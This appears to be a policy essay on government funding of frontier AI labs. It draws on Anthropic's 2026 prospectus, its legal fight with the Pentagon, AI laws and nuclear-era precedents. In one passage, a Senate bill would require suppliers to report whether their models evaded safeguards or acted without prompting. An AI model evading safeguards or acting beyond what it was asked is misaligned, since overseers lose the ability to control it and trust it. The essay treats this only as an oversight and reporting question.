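A US company that wants to sell shares to the public must publish a prospectus, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026, and much of what outsiders know about the cost of running a frontier lab comes from it. Parekh counts 94 pages of risks in it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its own technology, and of its dispute with the Pentagon.

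According to Mowshowitz, the filing also shows that the founders can control Anthropic more or less indefinitely through a special class of shares. Together with the employees, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. He also reads the business plan as depending on self-improving AI, which Anthropic thinks it needs to keep up with its rivals.

A prospectus provides limited oversight. Securities law protects investors, so a company mainly has to describe dangers that could cost them money. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger of its technology to sound like a normal company. Anthropic also revealed all this only when it wanted to sell shares, and OpenAI has not yet published anything comparable.

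A lab funded by defence contracts would have less need to sell shares, and a government-owned lab would have none to sell. But state funding doesn't have to be secret. NASA published its annual spending on Apollo, down to the cost of developing engines. If the Energy Department paid for AI in the same way, the public might learn more about it than it knew about Anthropic before October 2026. A programme for spying or cyber operations would more likely be hidden in the intelligence budget.

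### Laws that exempt defence

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a government or a private company. The exclusion has to be exclusive use, so the Act still covers a model that a lab sells to both hospitals and an army. If the hospitals stopped buying it and only the army was left, the same model could fall outside the Act.

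California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Developers can redact what they publish to protect national security, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The Pentagon could therefore override some of California's requirements by putting secrecy terms in its contracts.

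SB 53's main duties also apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and New York's RAISE Act will use the same threshold from January 2027. A lab that lost most of its customers might fall below that threshold while still training frontier models on a government's computers. States have even less power over a federal laboratory, because they generally can't regulate the federal government unless Congress agrees.

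*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the newsletter Transformer, describes three major proposals in Congress for national AI rules, none of which is law. Each would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. If one passed and the federal government later rescued a lab, the regulator might have to block a project the administration was funding.

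### When the promoter is also the regulator

The US tried a similar arrangement with nuclear power. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which already made the country's nuclear weapons, had to encourage companies to build reactors and also decide whether those reactors were safe. In 1956 its advisers doubted that anyone knew enough to run an experimental reactor safely at a site near Detroit. The commission kept their report from the public and approved construction anyway. Part of the reactor's core melted in 1966, although nobody was hurt. The AEC also declined to publish a mid-1960s study that found the worst possible accident could be more serious than the commission had estimated. It released the papers only in 1973.

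Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. It gave the licensing of civilian reactors to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and gave weapons and research to a separate agency whose work later passed to the Energy Department. This removed the worst of the conflict for private reactors.

But the new regulator had no control over the government's own weapons plants, which largely supervised themselves. In 1989 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for warheads. The company that ran it for the Energy Department later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. Congress had created a safety board for the weapons plants the year before the raid, but the board can only make recommendations.

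A state AI programme would resemble the nuclear weapons plants more than the private reactors. Separating the agency that promotes AI from the one that regulates it would therefore do little good unless the regulator had authority over the government's own project, including the secret parts.

The US government is already both a customer and a regulator of frontier AI. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic took both offline. *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) cites reports that Amazon had warned the White House about one of the models. Amazon owns part of Anthropic but also sells rival models. Outsiders could not check whether the order was justified, and a security executive complained that there was nothing "open and public" about how officials had judged the danger.

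### What a government controls better

A government can give orders to a programme it owns. In November 1969 President Nixon ended America's offensive biological weapons programme without needing a new law or a company's consent, and the military destroyed its stocks over the next few years.

At a government laboratory, inspectors with security clearances could also read the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's review and report on it to Congress.

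Legislators briefed in secret could not tell the public what they learned, and secret oversight may not be enough. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that officials were relying on a secret interpretation of the Patriot Act, but he wasn't allowed to say what it was. In 2013 Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Members of the intelligence committees had known about this for years, but Congress ended it only in 2015, after the public found out.

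States can also limit their own programmes by treaty. Under a 1987 agreement, the US and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors from each side watched. State ownership made this easier because neither government had to persuade a private owner to give anything up. But state ownership isn't essential, since inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention also visit private factories.

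State ownership does not guarantee compliance with treaties either. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, in 1972 and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Inspectors could count large AI data centres much as they once counted missiles, but they would struggle to detect the better training methods that a state programme on a flat budget would rely on.

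### Total Information Awareness

Congress can stop a state programme quickly once the public objects. Total Information Awareness, a DARPA programme started in 2002, aimed to find terrorists by searching for patterns in huge collections of records such as travel bookings, purchases and medical files. Newspapers drew attention to it that November. Congress restricted its use against Americans early in 2003 and ended its funding in September, less than eleven months after the newspaper coverage.

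But the same spending law that ended the public programme let some of its tools continue for foreign intelligence. A few members of Congress approved this work in secret, with the details in a classified annex. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported that two of the most important parts had moved to a research group at the National Security Agency's headquarters under new names.

DARPA had also described the programme fairly openly, which gave journalists something to find. A classified AI programme would give them much less.

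### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026 was partly about a similar kind of surveillance. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than its ordinary customers, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The agencies could use Claude for intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude, alter the model or switch it off. The Pentagon recorded no concern about supply-chain risk in that period and gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after an 18-month review.

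In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, an objection that better models might remove. Its objection to surveillance was more lasting. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had told officials that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a lawful use could still be an abuse.

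On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he threatened to label it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that might sabotage military systems, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it. The first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, and the second implied that it was essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

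The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* pointed out that the ban, taken literally, would have stopped Nvidia from selling chips to Anthropic. Hours later, OpenAI signed the deal that Anthropic had refused.

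The formal letter, which reached Anthropic on 4 March, was much narrower. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only customers' use of Claude in their Pentagon contracts, and he offered to supply the models at nominal cost while the military found replacements. On the morning the letter arrived, the official who had written the risk assessment emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

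Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the measures before her. Her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* describes a disagreement over whether a company or the department should decide what the company's AI can safely do. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation under the second law. The judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

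On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for publicly criticising it, and had not given the company a chance to respond beforehand. The government had first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but later argued that the company might tamper with a future version. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

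On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "had ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. The ruling differs from Judge Lin's partly because the law in her case concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the law in the D.C. Circuit case covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a system.

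CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority considered only a supplier's actions, not its motives. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had found no sign of malice at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She warned that the majority's reading makes a risk of any contractor willing and able to enforce limits that the department thinks unreasonable.

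Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

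The Pentagon had a reasonable argument, despite the insults. Writing for a Trump-aligned think tank, Thayer (2026) objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses. Voters can't remove a company's chief executive, so it is fair to ask why he should set limits on the military. But Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier, which would have solved the problem without a blacklist.

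Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports an official's estimate that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved by 10 September. The eight companies that signed agreements in May had accepted "lawful operational use". Anthropic's refusal therefore did little to restrict what the military could do with AI, but the public learned from it what the Pentagon wanted, and officials had to explain themselves to judges because of the lawsuits. If the same disagreement had arisen inside a government laboratory, a director might have obeyed or resigned without anyone outside hearing of it.

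### What could a lab without customers refuse?

Anthropic could afford to refuse because Defense Department contracts were only about 1% of its revenue at the time, and it had just raised about $30 billion from investors. The threat to its other business was much more serious. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted it with concerns, and it told the court that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the measures stood. Lin's order limited the damage, and by the end of October Anthropic's annualized revenue was almost six times its February level.

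Suppose instead that a lab came to rely on the state after a crash, spending $40 billion a year with $10 billion from customers and the rest from the Pentagon. If it refused an order and lost the contract, it might still be able to run its existing models for customers, but it could no longer afford to develop frontier models. Managers who wanted to stay at the frontier would be under enormous pressure to obey.

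The lab's legal protection might also be weaker. Lin noted that the government can restrict its employees' speech more than the public's, and that the Supreme Court has extended this rule to some contractors. She decided that the rule didn't apply to Anthropic, which would have won under it anyway. A lab that worked almost entirely for the government would probably have a harder case, and one that the government owned would be in no position to sue.

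Commercial revenue makes it possible for a lab to refuse, but not likely. OpenAI had plenty of revenue and signed within hours. Having no competitors might also give a lab that depends on state funding more bargaining power than its finances alone would. Hegseth told Anthropic at the February meeting that he had many other vendors, yet moving most of the classified work took more than six months. If there were a single national project, the Pentagon would have no other supplier, but the government could replace the project's managers.

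Researchers can also refuse, by resigning. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic. People like them can easily find other work during a boom, but they would have fewer jobs to choose from after a crash.

### The October 2026 Senate bill

The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, a bill from the Republican senator Jim Banks and the Democratic senator Kirsten Gillibrand, would give the Pentagon more information about the companies that supply its frontier AI (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and whether their models had evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. They would have to report incidents such as the theft of weights within 72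 hours, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour within seven days. Every 90 days, they would have to certify that their information was still accurate.

A government that depended on one or two labs would need this information, and any lab it kept in business would easily meet the $100 million threshold. But the reports would go to the Pentagon and would mostly cover the suppliers' conduct. The public wouldn't learn from them how the military was using the models, which was the subject of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The bill also applies to contractors, so a lab staffed by federal employees might not have to report.

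### Would an industry agreement on pace bind a state programme?

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, it won't otherwise slow its AI development unless the whole industry does.

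An agreement like this would bind only the companies that signed it, not government laboratories, and the Pentagon could write a contract that required a signatory to go faster than the agreement allowed. If private labs slowed down and a state programme didn't, the state programme would eventually take the lead. The Pentagon's top AI officer has already rejected a slowdown as "unilateral disarmament", so the US government would probably limit its own programme only if China did the same. That would require a treaty, or at least a deal that each side could check.

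If the government did want a limit, it could enforce one on its own programme more easily than companies could enforce one among themselves. Rivals that agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, and any of them can leave the agreement. Congress could forbid officials to spend public money on a training run above a certain size until an independent body had approved the safeguards. That rule would not restrain private labs that still had their own money, but there might be few of them after a crash.

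### Conditions Congress could attach to the money

Congress would have the most power before the first payment, when a failing lab and its supporters in government would accept almost any terms. It could start by restricting the uses that Anthropic tried to exclude. An "any lawful use" clause depends on what the law allows, so a ban on a particular kind of surveillance would apply to every supplier with that clause. Elected politicians would have set the limit, and no company would have to defend it alone.

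The ban would need to cover secret budgets and describe the banned activity instead of naming a programme, or officials could move the work elsewhere, as they did with Total Information Awareness. Congress would also have to check how the money was used sooner than it did with Strategic Computing.

A regulator for the programme would need its own budget, staff with clearances and the power to stop a training run. The safety board for the nuclear weapons plants has no comparable power to stop work. Congress could also require an annual public report on total spending, total compute, the share used for development and any serious incidents. This would replace some of what investors now learn from a prospectus. China would probably learn little from the report that it couldn't estimate from satellite pictures of the data centres, except the share used for development.

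Another useful condition would require the lab to keep selling its models to ordinary customers wherever that was safe. The lab would then have some income of its own if it needed to refuse an order from the state. Its models would not be exclusively military, so European law would still cover those sold in Europe, and customers would notice some of their faults. Models too dangerous to sell, such as those designed to break into computer systems, would need the most oversight, but this condition wouldn't work for them.

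Congress would also have to decide how long to commit the money for. Annual votes would give it more control but could deter chip makers. To avoid this, Congress could commit to funding the buildings and chips for five years and approve the budget for new training runs each year.
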